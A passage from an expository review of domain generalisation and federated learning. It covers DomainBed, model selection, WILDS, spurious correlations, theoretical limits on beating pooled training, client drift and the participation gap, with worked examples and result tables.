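| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
| Mixup | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| GroupDRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat pooled training by more than one point in any column. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute pooled training's strength to careful tuning, strong data augmentation (random cropping and recolouring of the training images) and a larger network than earlier studies used. They don't claim to have refuted the earlier papers, since the special methods might also improve with a better network. But much of the progress those papers reported came from comparing the special methods with a weak version of pooled training.

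### Why model selection decides the ranking

Suppose sketches are the hidden domain. The most common way to choose among the 20 models is to take the one that is most accurate on the 20% of photographs, paintings and cartoons that DomainBed kept out of training. This makes sense if sketches are similar enough to the other three domains for the same model to do best on both.

Another way to choose hyperparameters is to imitate the real test. For each choice, one trains on two of the three available domains, tests on the third, and averages the results over the three possible splits. One then trains a final model on all three domains, using the hyperparameters with the best average. This assumes that the hidden domain differs from the training domains in much the same way as they differ from one another.

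Finally, one can choose the model that does best on labelled sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include this method for comparison but don't consider it a valid test, because a team with labelled sketches could simply train on them. Choosing models this way raised pooled training's average by 1.9 points over the first way, which is more than any method's lead over pooled training in any column. A paper could therefore report an improvement even if its method were identical to pooled training, provided it tuned its own method on test images and the pooled baseline on training images.

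The choice of selection method matters most on Colored MNIST, where colour is a good guide to the label in two domains and nearly always wrong in the third. With selection on the training domains, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and pooled training 52.0%, which is about the average of 73% in two domains and 10% in the third. With selection on the test domain, IRM rose to 70.2% and pooled training only to 58.5%. Some of IRM's 20 models had evidently learned to use shape, but when colour is a good guide in both training domains, models that use colour score higher on them, so selection on those domains rejects the models that use shape.

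Leaving out a training domain did not solve the problem. Colored MNIST has only two training domains at a time, so each trial model learned from just one, and IRM needs at least two sources to compare. Average accuracy on the dataset fell to between 29% and 43%, depending on the method.

Colored MNIST also accounts for the leads of MMD and IRM over pooled training in the table. Over the other six datasets, with selection on the test domain, pooled training averaged 70.7%, MMD 70.4% and IRM about 69%. With selection by leaving out a training domain, pooled training averaged 68.7% and MMD 68.4%. CORAL's small leads do not depend on Colored MNIST. Over the same six datasets, it beat pooled training by 0.3 points with selection on the test domain and by 0.8 points with selection by leaving out a training domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that anyone proposing a method should also specify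 how to choose its hyperparameters, because that choice, like the method itself, rests on assumptions about the new domain.

### Real sources in WILDS

Few companies need a model trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and those that do can collect cartoons for training. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues built WILDS (2021) from shifts that occur in practice. Its ten datasets include wildlife photographs from different cameras (iWildCam), tissue slides from different hospitals (Camelyon17), satellite images from different regions, and online comments.

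Standard training did substantially worse under shift on every dataset, and existing methods for handling shift did not remove the gap. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) notes that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks did not remove it.

### What pretrained weights contribute

DomainBed starts every model from a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, except on its two datasets of digits. Yu and colleagues tested how much of the final accuracy comes from that network. They compared training only the last layer on the training domains, which leaves the ImageNet features unchanged, with fine-tuning the whole network. Fine-tuning gives the training domains more influence on the model, so it should help if the benchmark measures what models learn from those domains. The table orders test domains by their distance from ImageNet, measured by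 FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images.

| Test domain | Distance from ImageNet (FID) | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, real photographs | 57 | 79.7% | 75.7% |
| Office-Home, art | 62 | 64.0% | 61.1% |
| Office-Home, product pictures | 78 | 77.7% | 73.9% |
| Office-Home, clip art | 92 | 50.3% | 51.1% |
| PACS, art paintings | 128 | 71.8% | 86.1% |
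| PACS, cartoons | 149 | 53.8% | 80.4% |
| PACS, sketches | 210 | 45.9% | 77.1% |

Learning more from the training domains made the model worse on the domains closest to ImageNet. A high score on those domains mostly reflects what the network learned in pretraining, so a method could rank higher just by preserving it. This makes it harder to compare methods, but it's no reason for a hospital to avoid pretrained networks. Yu and colleagues recommend the strongest available pretrained weights to anyone who only wants good performance.

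Yu and colleagues suggest comparing methods by training from scratch or by starting from a network that learned from images without labels. On Office-Home, fine-tuning such a network scored 57.3%, against 43.4% for training only its last layer. This is only a partial remedy, because these networks have still seen ImageNet's images. Yu and colleagues also found that the ranking of ten methods was closer to the ranking from scratch when the networks had learned without labels (a rank correlation of about 0.6) than when they had learned with labels (0.26). With only ten methods, though, that difference could easily be due to chance.

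They also object to using a single test domain. DomainBed allows different hyperparameters for each hidden domain, whereas a company usually has to ship one model to all its customers. A single test domain also makes it easier to gain from using the test data to choose hyperparameters. On one half of NICO++, a dataset of objects photographed in different surroundings, choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy added 1.26 points with one test domain but 0.72 when the same hyperparameters had to be used for three. On the other half, the gain fell from 0.49 to 0.10 points.

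### Does any method now beat pooled training?

Yu and colleagues ran ten methods on five datasets with both changes and compared the results with those under the old rules. The table gives average accuracy for five methods.

| Starting network | Pooled training | SWAD | CORAL | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained with labels (old rules) | 69.6% | 72.9% | 70.9% | 67.5% | 67.6% |
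| ResNet-50, trained without labels | 65.7% | 69.0% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 64.9% |
| Vision transformer, trained without labels | 71.8% | 73.8% | 71.9% | 71.6% | 71.3% |

SWAD ranked first every time, beating pooled training by 2.0 to 3.3 points, and it also ranked first when models were trained from scratch. It averages a network's weights over many training steps, which tends to find solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. SWAD still minimises the pooled loss and includes nothing designed to find features that hold in every source, so the most reliable improvement came from a better way of doing pooled training.

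CORAL, which does use source labels, was also ahead each time, but its lead shrank to 0.1 points with the vision transformer. Other rankings were unstable. Fishr, another invariance method, dropped from third place to eighth and sixth under the new rules.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) offers an explanation for the poor results of special methods. On most problems, these methods lost less accuracy than pooled training did between training domains and unseen ones, but they were still less accurate on the unseen ones. For example, a method that falls from 85% to 78% loses less than one that falls from 90% to 80%, but its final accuracy is lower. The paper hypothesises that the added penalties make the model fit its training data less well, and that this lowers accuracy on unseen domains by more than the smaller drop raises it.

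Recent successes for invariance methods come mainly from tests designed around a misleading feature. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), IRM was tested on all nine combinations of three text datasets and three kinds of planted shortcut. It beat pooled training by 6.9 to 58.1 points when the shortcut was reversed at test time, but was 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on new data like the training data. Whether to accept such a trade-off depends on how often reversals occur. For example, a method that loses 5 points at ordinary sites and gains 30 at reversed ones does better on average if more than one site in seven is reversed.

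No invariance method reliably beats pooled training on natural shifts in these results, and this may be due to the benchmarks as much as the methods.

### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that on many datasets, models with higher accuracy on ordinary test data also had higher accuracy under shift, and most lay close to a single trend line, like the one that defines effective robustness. If misleading features did serious damage in the benchmarks, some models with high ordinary accuracy should do badly under shift, because they exploit those features most. Many researchers therefore took the trend as a sign that spurious correlations are rarely a problem in practice.

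Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line is a sign that a benchmark is unsuitable. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They also audit leading datasets and find that most still have accuracy on the line. By their argument, researchers cannot use these datasets to test whether a method protects against spurious correlations, and it is unsurprising that pooled training often scores best on them.

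Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the concern with a dataset for detecting collapsed lungs. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also show a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital whose images follow the same pattern, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

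#### How far must a misleading feature weaken?

A small example shows what a benchmark must contain for invariant features to pay. Suppose a model computes one score from the lungs and another from a breathing tube. At the training hospitals, each score averages +1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for others, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. Half of the patients have pneumonia. Pooled training gives both scores equal weight. At a new hospital, the lung score behaves as before but the tube score averages $+t$ and $-t$. The pooled rule's accuracy there is

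$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+t}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Tube score at the new hospital | Pooled rule | Lungs only |
|---|---|---|
| As in training ($t=1$) | 92% | 84% |
| Half as strong ($t=0.5$) | 86% | 84% |
| Unrelated to pneumonia ($t=0$) | 76% | 84% |
| Reversed ($t=-1$) | 50% | 84% |

The two rules are equally accurate at $t=\sqrt2-1\approx0.41$, so the tube's link with pneumonia must lose almost 60% of its strength before ignoring the tube becomes more accurate. Pooled training will therefore have the advantage on a benchmark where misleading features weaken only a little.

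The example also shows how the trend line can fail to hold. Suppose several models read the lungs equally well but give the tube different weights, between zero and the weight it has in the pooled rule. The models that rely more on the tube have higher accuracy at the training hospitals. They also have higher accuracy at a new hospital with $t=1$, but lower accuracy at one with $t=0$ or below.

It is less safe to reason in reverse and infer from a rising line that there are no harmful shifts, because models also differ in how much diagnostic information they extract from the lungs. Suppose the tube's association with the diagnosis is reversed at the new hospital, and three networks have lung scores that average ±1, ±1.5 and ±2. With the weights that pooled training would produce, their accuracy is 92%, 96% and 99% at the training hospitals and 50%, 76% and 91% at the new one. Accuracy rises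 in both places, yet each network would do better at the new hospital without the tube. An audit based on trend lines could therefore reject a benchmark that does contain a harmful shift.

Averages can hide such shifts too. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the test sets of common benchmarks for images on which models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse. The subsets they found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. If one model scores 5 points lower than another on 60% of the test images and 20 points higher on the rest, its average accuracy is still 5 points higher, which hides the loss. A search through thousands of images could turn up some such subsets by chance, but the images in these subsets also shared recognisable themes, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

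The method must also be able to isolate the misleading feature. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that datasets like Colored MNIST suit invariance methods because the misleading signal is simple and changes a lot between domains. In most of DomainBed, the differences are subtle and spread over many features. Even on coloured digits, IRM's advantage over pooled training shrank with more data. With 500 training images, IRM reached 72% and pooled training 69%; with 2,000, they reached 91% and 90%. Training on grey images did better than either, so removing a known misleading feature from the data may be the best option where possible.

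Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, to build better benchmarks. A pandemic can suddenly change which patients a hospital X-rays and which equipment is visible in the images, so correlations that had seemed reliable may break without anyone altering the images.

### Theoretical limits on beating pooled training

Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods*, ask whether any method could do much better than pooled training. They assume that training and test domains come from the same population and that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in all of them, which is covariate shift. They measure excess error, the amount by which a trained model's average error on new domains exceeds that of the best model in its class. With $E$ domains and $n$ examples from each, pooled training's excess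 error is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{En}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{E}}$$

for typical classes of model.

They then prove that every method has an excess error of at least this order on some problem. The proof combines two extreme cases. In the first, all domains are identical, so the task is ordinary learning from $En$ examples. In the second, each domain consists of a single image repeated $n$ times, so the learner has only $E$ distinct examples. Every method has at least the usual error for $En$ examples in the first case and for $E$ examples in the second, so both limits apply to a general-purpose method.

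"The same order" still allows differences that would matter in practice. Gouk and colleagues describe the constants in their two bounds as relatively close. But if the complexity of the model class falls exactly as one over the square root of the number of examples, the upper bound is about ten times the lower one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a lead as large as SWAD's. It also concerns the hardest problems, such as a hospital X-raying one patient repeatedly, which real hospitals don't do.

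Gouk and colleagues get similar results under two stricter assumptions. If the distance between any two domains, suitably measured, is at most $\sigma$, the excess error of pooled training is at most $\sigma$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt{En}$. This bound is useful when there are few domains. If every image that can occur in one domain can occur in all of them, and its probability differs between domains by a factor of at most $\rho$, the $1/\sqrt E$ term disappears. Enough data from a single source is then sufficient, provided the model class contains the correct rule. This fits the argument that a new source helps by supplying inputs that the pool lacks.

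The theorems assume that $P(y\mid x)$ is the same in every domain, which limits their relevance to invariance. If a breathing tube predicts pneumonia at one hospital but not at another, patients with the same X-ray can have different probabilities of pneumonia at the two hospitals, and the theorems do not apply. IRM is not meant for problems where the assumption holds. The theorems also do not conflict with the example from Dwork and colleagues in which pooled training fails in half of all domains, because Gouk and colleagues bound only the average error.

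For covariate shift, they recommend simpler or more strongly regularised models than for familiar domains, because a model can overfit to a handful of domains even when it has plenty of images. They also recommend building known invariances into the network. For instance, if rotation never changes a label, a network whose output cannot depend on rotation needs fewer training domains.

### Why the rankings do not measure the value of more sources

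DomainBed compares methods on fixed sets of sources. Every model tested on PACS trains on three domains, and the number ranges from two to five across the seven datasets. The finding that CORAL and pooled training perform about equally on PACS therefore does not show whether a fourth training domain would help either of them. According to the formula of Gouk and colleagues, the number of domains could matter much more than the choice of method. With three domains of 2,500 images each, the formula's two terms are about 0.01 and 0.58, ignoring constants. Quadrupling the number of images per domain would lower their sum by less than 0.01, while quadrupling the number of domains would halve it.

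Having few sources may also put some methods at a disadvantage. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, IRM needs more sources than non-invariant features, and two to five sources are unlikely to be enough for photographs.

Comparing scores across hidden domains is not a controlled experiment, because the test images change along with the training domains. Rotated MNIST comes closest to one, since its domains differ only in angle. Pooled training reached about 99% accuracy at the four middle angles but 95.6% and 96.7% at the two extremes, where all the training angles lie on one side. There were always five training domains, so their position relative to the test domain mattered.

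Salaudeen and Koyejo varied the training sources by adding an extra Colored MNIST domain. Adding a domain with mostly reversed colours made accuracy more even across test domains, with a standard deviation below ten points. Adding another domain where colour predicted the label well left accuracy in the worst test domain far below the median.

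## Do diverse clients help a federated model on clients it has never seen?

Benchmarks such as DomainBed assume that one team holds all the training data. Hospitals often cannot merge their patients' records, but they can train a shared model by federated learning. A federation may therefore cover more kinds of hospital than any single team could. But its members train separately part of the time, which can make the shared model worse than a model trained on the same data pooled together.

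### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Németh, Fanì and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Driven Learning*, describe one round of it. A server sends the network's current weights, $w^t$, to some or all of the clients. Each chosen client $k$ continues training on its own $n_k$ examples, perhaps for several passes, and returns its new weights, $w_k^{t+1}$. The server replaces the shared weights with the average

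$$w^{t+1}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_k^{t+1},$$

where $n$ is the chosen clients' total number of examples. Then the next round begins.

In a hypothetical federation, the NIH holds 0.73 of the radiographs and Mount Sinai holds 0.27. One of the network's weights is 0.50 at the start of a round. Training at the NIH moves it to 0.60, and training at Mount Sinai moves it to 0.20. The new shared value is 0.73 × 0.60 + 0.27 × 0.20, or about 0.49, so the two changes almost cancel out.

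FedAvg has the same goal as pooled training. If every client takes part and takes a single gradient step on all its data, the result is identical to one step of pooled training. But sending millions of weights back and forth is slow, so clients usually take many steps between rounds.

### How clients drift apart

Client drift is the pull of each client's local training towards its own optimum and away from the shared one. Suppose the model has a single weight $w$, and two clients with equally many examples have the losses

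$$F_1(w)=\tfrac12 w^2,\qquad F_2(w)=\tfrac92 (w-1)^2.$$

The first loss is lowest at 0 and the second at 1. Their average is lowest where their slopes cancel, $w+9(w-1)=0$, so the shared optimum is 0.9. It is close to 1 because the second loss is nine times as steep.

If each client trains until it minimizes its own loss, the two clients return 0 and 1, and the server averages these to 0.5. More rounds do not help, because the clients return 0 and 1 from any starting point. The average loss is 0.625 at 0.5, compared with 0.225 at the shared optimum.

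The error depends on how much the clients train between rounds. The table shows where the shared weight settles with a learning rate of 0.1, so each step subtracts a tenth of the slope from $w$.

| Local steps per round | Shared weight after many rounds | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.316 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.563 |
| Until local training is complete | 0.50 | 0.625 |

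This error arises because a plain average ignores how steeply each client's loss rises away from its own optimum. If the two losses were equally steep, the shared optimum would be 0.5, and averaging the fully trained models would give that value even though the clients' optima differ.

FedProx, a well-known remedy, adds a penalty of $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w-w^t\|^2$ to each client's loss, which discourages large moves away from the shared weights. If the clients in the example train fully with this penalty, the shared weight settles at $9(1+\mu)/(18+10\mu)$. This is 0.50 without a penalty, 0.84 at $\mu=10$ and 0.89 at $\mu=100$. However, a large penalty slows training, and at $\mu=100$ each round covers less than 5% of the remaining distance.

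Another method, Scaffold, estimates how each client's slope differs from the average slope and subtracts that difference during local training. At $w=0.9$ the slopes are 0.9 and −0.9, so their average is zero and the correction cancels both. Neither client then moves away from the shared optimum.

### The same data, split differently

If the two clients swap half of their examples so that both have the same mixture, the combined data stay the same. Each client then has the loss $2.5(w-0.9)^2+0.225$, and FedAvg converges to $w=0.9$ however long the clients train between rounds.

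"Heterogeneity" can refer to two things. Joint diversity is the variety in all the clients' data combined, which determines what the model could learn. The partition is how those data are split among the clients, which affects how close federated training comes to learning it. When a hospital with unusual patients joins, it may fill a gap in the joint data and also add a client whose optimum is very different from the other clients'.

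In *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Hussaini, Theiß and Stein (2025) show how much the partition can matter. They split CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, among 100 clients in several ways. For each split, they ran FedAvg for 100 rounds, with five passes through the local data per round. The table gives accuracy on the combined test photographs of all clients.

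| Partition | FedAvg | Clients training alone, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts, all ten classes equally common | 64.8% | 36.2% |
| Unequal amounts, all ten classes equally common | 67.1% | 32.6% |
| Equal amounts, unequal mix of classes | 62.3% | 31.3% |
| Two classes per client | 31.1% | 17.0% |

Moderate differences in the mix of classes lowered accuracy only slightly, but giving each client only two classes halved it. The two-class case shows client drift clearly. After a client's five local passes, its model was 88.0% accurate on the client's own two classes but only 17.5% accurate on the combined photographs. A model that predicts only two of the ten classes can score at most 20% on those photographs, so local training had removed nearly all of the shared model's ability to recognize the other eight.

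Hussaini and colleagues consider the two-class split unfair to FedAvg, and they did not tune the training settings for any partition. Better settings might narrow the difference. Even the worst federation did better on the combined photographs than clients training alone. Hussaini and colleagues call these photographs "out-of-distribution" because no single client has such a mixture, but all of the photographs belong to clients that took part in training.

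### Measuring the gap for new clients

To find out how a model performs on new clients, one has to keep some clients out of training altogether. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, treat clients as a random sample from a population, with each client's data a further sample. They set aside, for example, 20% of the clients, then 20% of the examples from each remaining client. This three-way split divides the total loss of performance into two parts:

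$$F_{\text{new clients}}-F_{\text{training}}=\underbrace{\big(F_{\text{new examples}}-F_{\text{training}}\big)}_{\text{out-of-sample gap}}+\underbrace{\big(F_{\text{new clients}}-F_{\text{new examples}}\big)}_{\text{participation gap}}.$$

$F_{\text{training}}$ is the average loss on the training examples, and $F_{\text{new examples}}$ is the expected loss on new examples from the participating clients. Earlier studies usually set aside either clients or examples, but not both, so they could not measure the participation gap separately.

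Yuan and colleagues measured it on six tasks. EMNIST contains handwriting, with only digits in one version and both digits and letters in the other. The two text tasks are predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays and the next word in posts on the programming site Stack Overflow. The table shows accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

| Task | Training examples | New examples, same clients | New clients | Participation gap | Gap with pooled training |
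|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, digits | 100.0 | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EMNIST, digits and letters | 91.8 | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.5 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| Shakespeare | 58.8 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Stack Overflow | 26.4 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The gap arises because the participating clients do not fully represent the population. Federated averaging is not the main cause, since the gap is about as large with pooled training. Federated training was also less accurate than pooled training on new clients. The largest difference was 3.3 points, on CIFAR-10.

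Most of these gaps look small, but on EMNIST digits the error rate rises from 0.4% for participating clients to 1.1% for new ones. Yuan and colleagues also found that new clients' accuracies had a longer tail at the low end than those of participating clients, which averages hide. On the two text tasks, the gap grew during training, which suggests that the model was overfitting to the participating clients. A hospital could also use the participation gap to estimate what it would gain by contributing data.

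### More clients with the same amount of data

When Yuan and colleagues trained on more clients, accuracy on new clients rose steadily and the participation gap tended to shrink. But each client added its own examples, so the total amount of data grew too.

They therefore ran a second experiment on EMNIST digits with the total number of training digits fixed. At one extreme, 5% of all clients took part with 128 digits each, and at the other, 80% took part with 8 digits each. Spreading the data over more clients improved accuracy on both new clients and new digits from participating clients. This agrees with the two-level sampling formula and with the robot experiments on rooms and demonstrations.

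However, the experiment changes the partition as well as the joint diversity. A client with 8 digits may take fewer local steps per round than one with 128, and fewer steps mean less drift. Pooled training on the same sets of digits would show how much of the improvement comes from the variety of handwriting alone.

### Why splitting by label hides the gap

Many federated learning studies create artificial clients from an ordinary dataset. A common method gives each client its own random label proportions, then draws images from the whole dataset to match them. One client may get mostly sixes and another mostly ones. When Yuan and colleagues split EMNIST digits this way, the clients' label proportions differed more than in the natural split by writer, but the participation gap was much smaller.

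A short calculation shows why. A client with many sixes has sixes by many different writers, so the images within a class have the same distribution at every client. If the model's expected loss on class $y$ is $r(y)$, the participation gap is

$$\sum_y\big(\bar p(y)-\hat p(y)\big)\,r(y),$$

where $\bar p(y)$ is the average share of class $y$ among all possible clients and $\hat p(y)$ is its average share among the participating ones. The gap vanishes once ten averages match, and they match quickly. If the share of sixes has a standard deviation of 0.2 between clients, its average over 100 clients has a standard error of just 0.02. With real writers, the participants would also have to cover the population's styles of handwriting, which takes many more people.

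Yuan and colleagues give a more general version of this argument, in which the gap shrinks more slowly if each client's data cover a narrower range. They checked this by estimating the entropy of each client's data, which averaged about 48 nats for clients split by label and 44 for real writers. The 4-nat difference means that the label-split clients' data spread over roughly $e^4\approx55$ times the volume of the real writers' data.

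The paper also proposes a way to create more realistic clients. A pretrained network turns each image into a list of features, and an algorithm groups similar images within each class, then matches groups across classes. One client might therefore get thin, slanted 6s and thin, slanted 1s. This brought back a participation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have no natural clients. The table's gaps for those two datasets come from this procedure, so their size depends on the grouping. For the tasks with real clients, the gap was between 0.3 and 0.9 points.

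### A benchmark that changes only the partition

A new client need not resemble the participants at all. Bai, Bagchi and Inouye (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithms for Federated Domain Generalization*, test models on domains that no client had in training, such as new wildlife cameras. They also control the partition without changing the joint data. If $n_d$ is the number of examples from domain $d$, and $C$ is the number of clients, client $c$ receives

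$$n_{d,c}=\lambda\,\frac{n_d}{C}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathbb 1[c\text{ is assigned }d]}{m_d}\,n_d$$

of them, where $m_d$ is the number of clients assigned domain $d$, and the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if client $c$ is one of them and 0 otherwise. At $\lambda=1$ every client has the same mixture. At $\lambda=0$ the clients differ as much as possible.

The PACS training domains contain 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. With 100 clients and $\lambda=1$, each client would get about 23 cartoons and 39 sketches (slightly fewer in practice, because some images are set aside for testing). With $\lambda=0$, 37 clients would have about 63 cartoons each, and the other 63 clients would have about 62 sketches each. With $\lambda=0.1$, each of those 37 clients would have about 59 cartoons and 4 sketches.

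Bai and colleagues tested 14 methods on seven datasets. The table shows results for FedAvg with 100 clients on six of them, leaving out a handwriting dataset that had almost no shift between domains. Scores are accuracy, except for iWildCam, which uses macro F1. In CelebA (hair colour in celebrity photographs) and CivilComments (abusive online comments), the test groups also occur in training, but in different proportions. Py150 is a code-completion task with programmers as domains.

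| Dataset | Pooled training | FedAvg, $\lambda=1$ | FedAvg, $\lambda=0.1$ | FedAvg, $\lambda=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Py150 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| iWildCam | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| CelebA | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CivilComments | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Within each row, the training data is the same, so its variety and quantity cannot explain the differences. On iWildCam, splitting the photographs evenly among clients lowered the score on new cameras by 0.04, and concentrating each camera's photographs at a few clients lowered it by another 0.10. On PACS and Camelyon17, the partition made almost no difference.

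It is unclear whether the losses on iWildCam are specific to new cameras. Bai and colleagues also report the ratio of federated to pooled scores on familiar domains, but for iWildCam these ratios match those for new cameras to three decimals, so one set may have been copied from the other.

On Camelyon17, FedAvg even beat pooled training. This may be chance, because accuracy on this dataset's test hospital can vary a lot between similar models. But averaging models may also help, as it does in SWAD. In a separate experiment on PACS, Bai and colleagues fixed the total computation and varied the number of rounds. Accuracy on the unseen domain peaked at only about ten rounds, although fewer rounds mean more local training per round and more drift.

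#### Splitting the data among more clients

Bai and colleagues warn that performance can fall from 90% to as little as 10% as the number of clients rises from 1 to 200. Their results for PACS show that the drop depends on the method. FedAvg's performance stayed about the same, while two specialised methods, FedADG and FedSR, failed beyond 20 clients. Yet FedADG scored 0.94 on PACS with 100 clients in the main comparison, so its failure may be due more to its many settings than to the number of clients.

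In this benchmark, adding clients divides the same photographs into smaller portions. This adds no variety and can only make the federation harder to train, whereas adding clients in Yuan and colleagues' experiments brought in handwriting from more people.

#### Do special methods help?

Six of the 14 methods, including IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, come from ordinary domain generalisation, and each client applies them to its own data. They need at least two domains, so at $\lambda=0$, where each PACS client has only one, they have nothing to compare. Even at $\lambda=0.1$, IRM and CORAL scored 0.86 on PACS, against 0.96 for FedAvg, because a client with mostly cartoons and, say, four sketches cannot learn much about what the two domains have in common.

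Four methods target unseen domains in a federation. FedDG splits each image into amplitudes, which mostly carry its style, and phases, which mostly carry its outlines. Clients share the amplitudes, so a hospital can train on its own images in another hospital's style and gain some of the federation's diversity. Bai and colleagues point out that sharing information about every image raises privacy concerns. In FedGMA, the server favours changes to the model whose direction most clients agree on, in the hope that these reflect features that hold everywhere. At $\lambda=0$, FedAvg scored 0.95 on PACS, FedDG 0.94 and FedGMA 0.72.

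On the four datasets with new test domains, no method beat FedAvg by more than about 0.01, much like the result for pooled training on DomainBed. On CelebA at $\lambda=0$, FedAvg scored 0.45, while Scaffold scored 0.80 and agnostic federated learning, a relative of GroupDRO, scored 0.83. So special methods helped most when the training data already included the groups that the model performed poorly on.

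### Choosing which clients take part

A server can also favour unusual clients when it chooses who takes part in each round. Németh and colleagues propose FedDiverse, a method for doing this. One of their tests uses Waterbirds, a dataset in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Of the 30 clients, 25 have this misleading pattern, three mainly have unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird, and two mainly have unequal numbers of the two backgrounds.

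If the server picks nine clients at random, it misses all five exceptions in about 14% of rounds and picks only 1.5 of them on average. FedDiverse picks clients with different kinds of imbalance. It measures the strength of the link between label $Y$ and background $A$ as

$$\frac{2\,I(Y;A)}{H(Y)+H(A)},$$

where $H$ is entropy and $I$ is mutual information. The result is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. Two further scores measure how unequal the labels are and how unequal the backgrounds are.

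Clients do not know which background each photograph has, so they must estimate it. After a short period of normal training, each client trains a model that relies mostly on easy patterns. The photographs this model gets wrong are probably those that break the pattern, such as waterbirds on land. The client uses them to train a classifier that recognises backgrounds. The client then computes its three scores and sends only those to the server.

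The server picks a first client at random, favoring clients with a strong link between label and background. It then adds the client whose scores are least similar to the first one's, and a third that differs from both. It repeats this until it has enough clients, changing the order of the three scores each time.

| Client selection | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| Random | 42.4% |
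| FedDiverse | 54.1% |
| POW-D (clients with the highest current loss) | 56.8% |

FedDiverse beat random selection on all seven test datasets, but outside Waterbirds its lead was only 1.4 to 4.3 points, with three runs per method. POW-D, which is simpler but needs loss values from clients in every round, beat FedDiverse on two of the seven. FedDiverse would have reached 58.9% on Waterbirds if the clients had known the true backgrounds, so errors in the estimates lowered its score by almost five points.

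These gains probably have little to do with drift. Adding FedProx's penalty to plain FedAvg with random selection left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds at about 32%. Even perfect optimisation would not have removed the problem, because background predicts the label in the joint data. Selecting unusual clients more often changes the mixture of data that the model effectively learns from, much as adding a source that breaks the misleading pattern does in pooled training. All these tests used a balanced set of familiar birds and backgrounds, so they do not measure performance on clients with unfamiliar ones.

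Hussaini and colleagues instead propose FLIU, in which each client begins a round with a blend of the shared model and its own previous model. With an equal blend, the shared model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.1% to 44.9% when clients had two classes each, but fell from 64.8% to 55.4% when they all had the same mixture of classes.

### Can differences between clients improve generalisation?

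Kavian, Chor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* that a federation generalises better when its clients' data differ more. They measure something different from the evidence on drift, so the two need not conflict. In their main analysis, each client trains a model once and the server averages the models once. Their generalisation error is the averaged model's expected loss on new data from the participating clients minus its loss on the training data. This is the out-of-sample gap of Yuan and colleagues, which involves no new clients.

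In their main example, two clients train support vector machines, linear classifiers that separate two classes by the widest possible margin. In the heterogeneous case, each client's inputs lie within a distance $\rho$ of its own centre, $a_1$ or $a_2$. In the homogeneous case, both clients draw from an equal mixture of the two regions. The test data come from that same mixture in both cases, so only the split of training data between the clients changes.

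Kavian and colleagues derive an upper bound on the generalisation error for each case. With a required margin of $\theta$, the bounds contain the factors

$$\Big(\frac{\rho}{\theta}\Big)^2\ \text{(heterogeneous)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\Big(\frac{\rho+\|a_1-a_2\|}{\theta}\Big)^2\ \text{(homogeneous)}.$$

With $\rho=0.2$, $\theta=1$ and centres 0.4 apart, these are 0.04 and 0.36. A client whose data fill a small region has less room to overfit. Kavian and colleagues also report experiments that agree with the bounds. An earlier study had found the opposite for clients with different labels, and they attribute this to the study using different numbers of rounds for different levels of heterogeneity.

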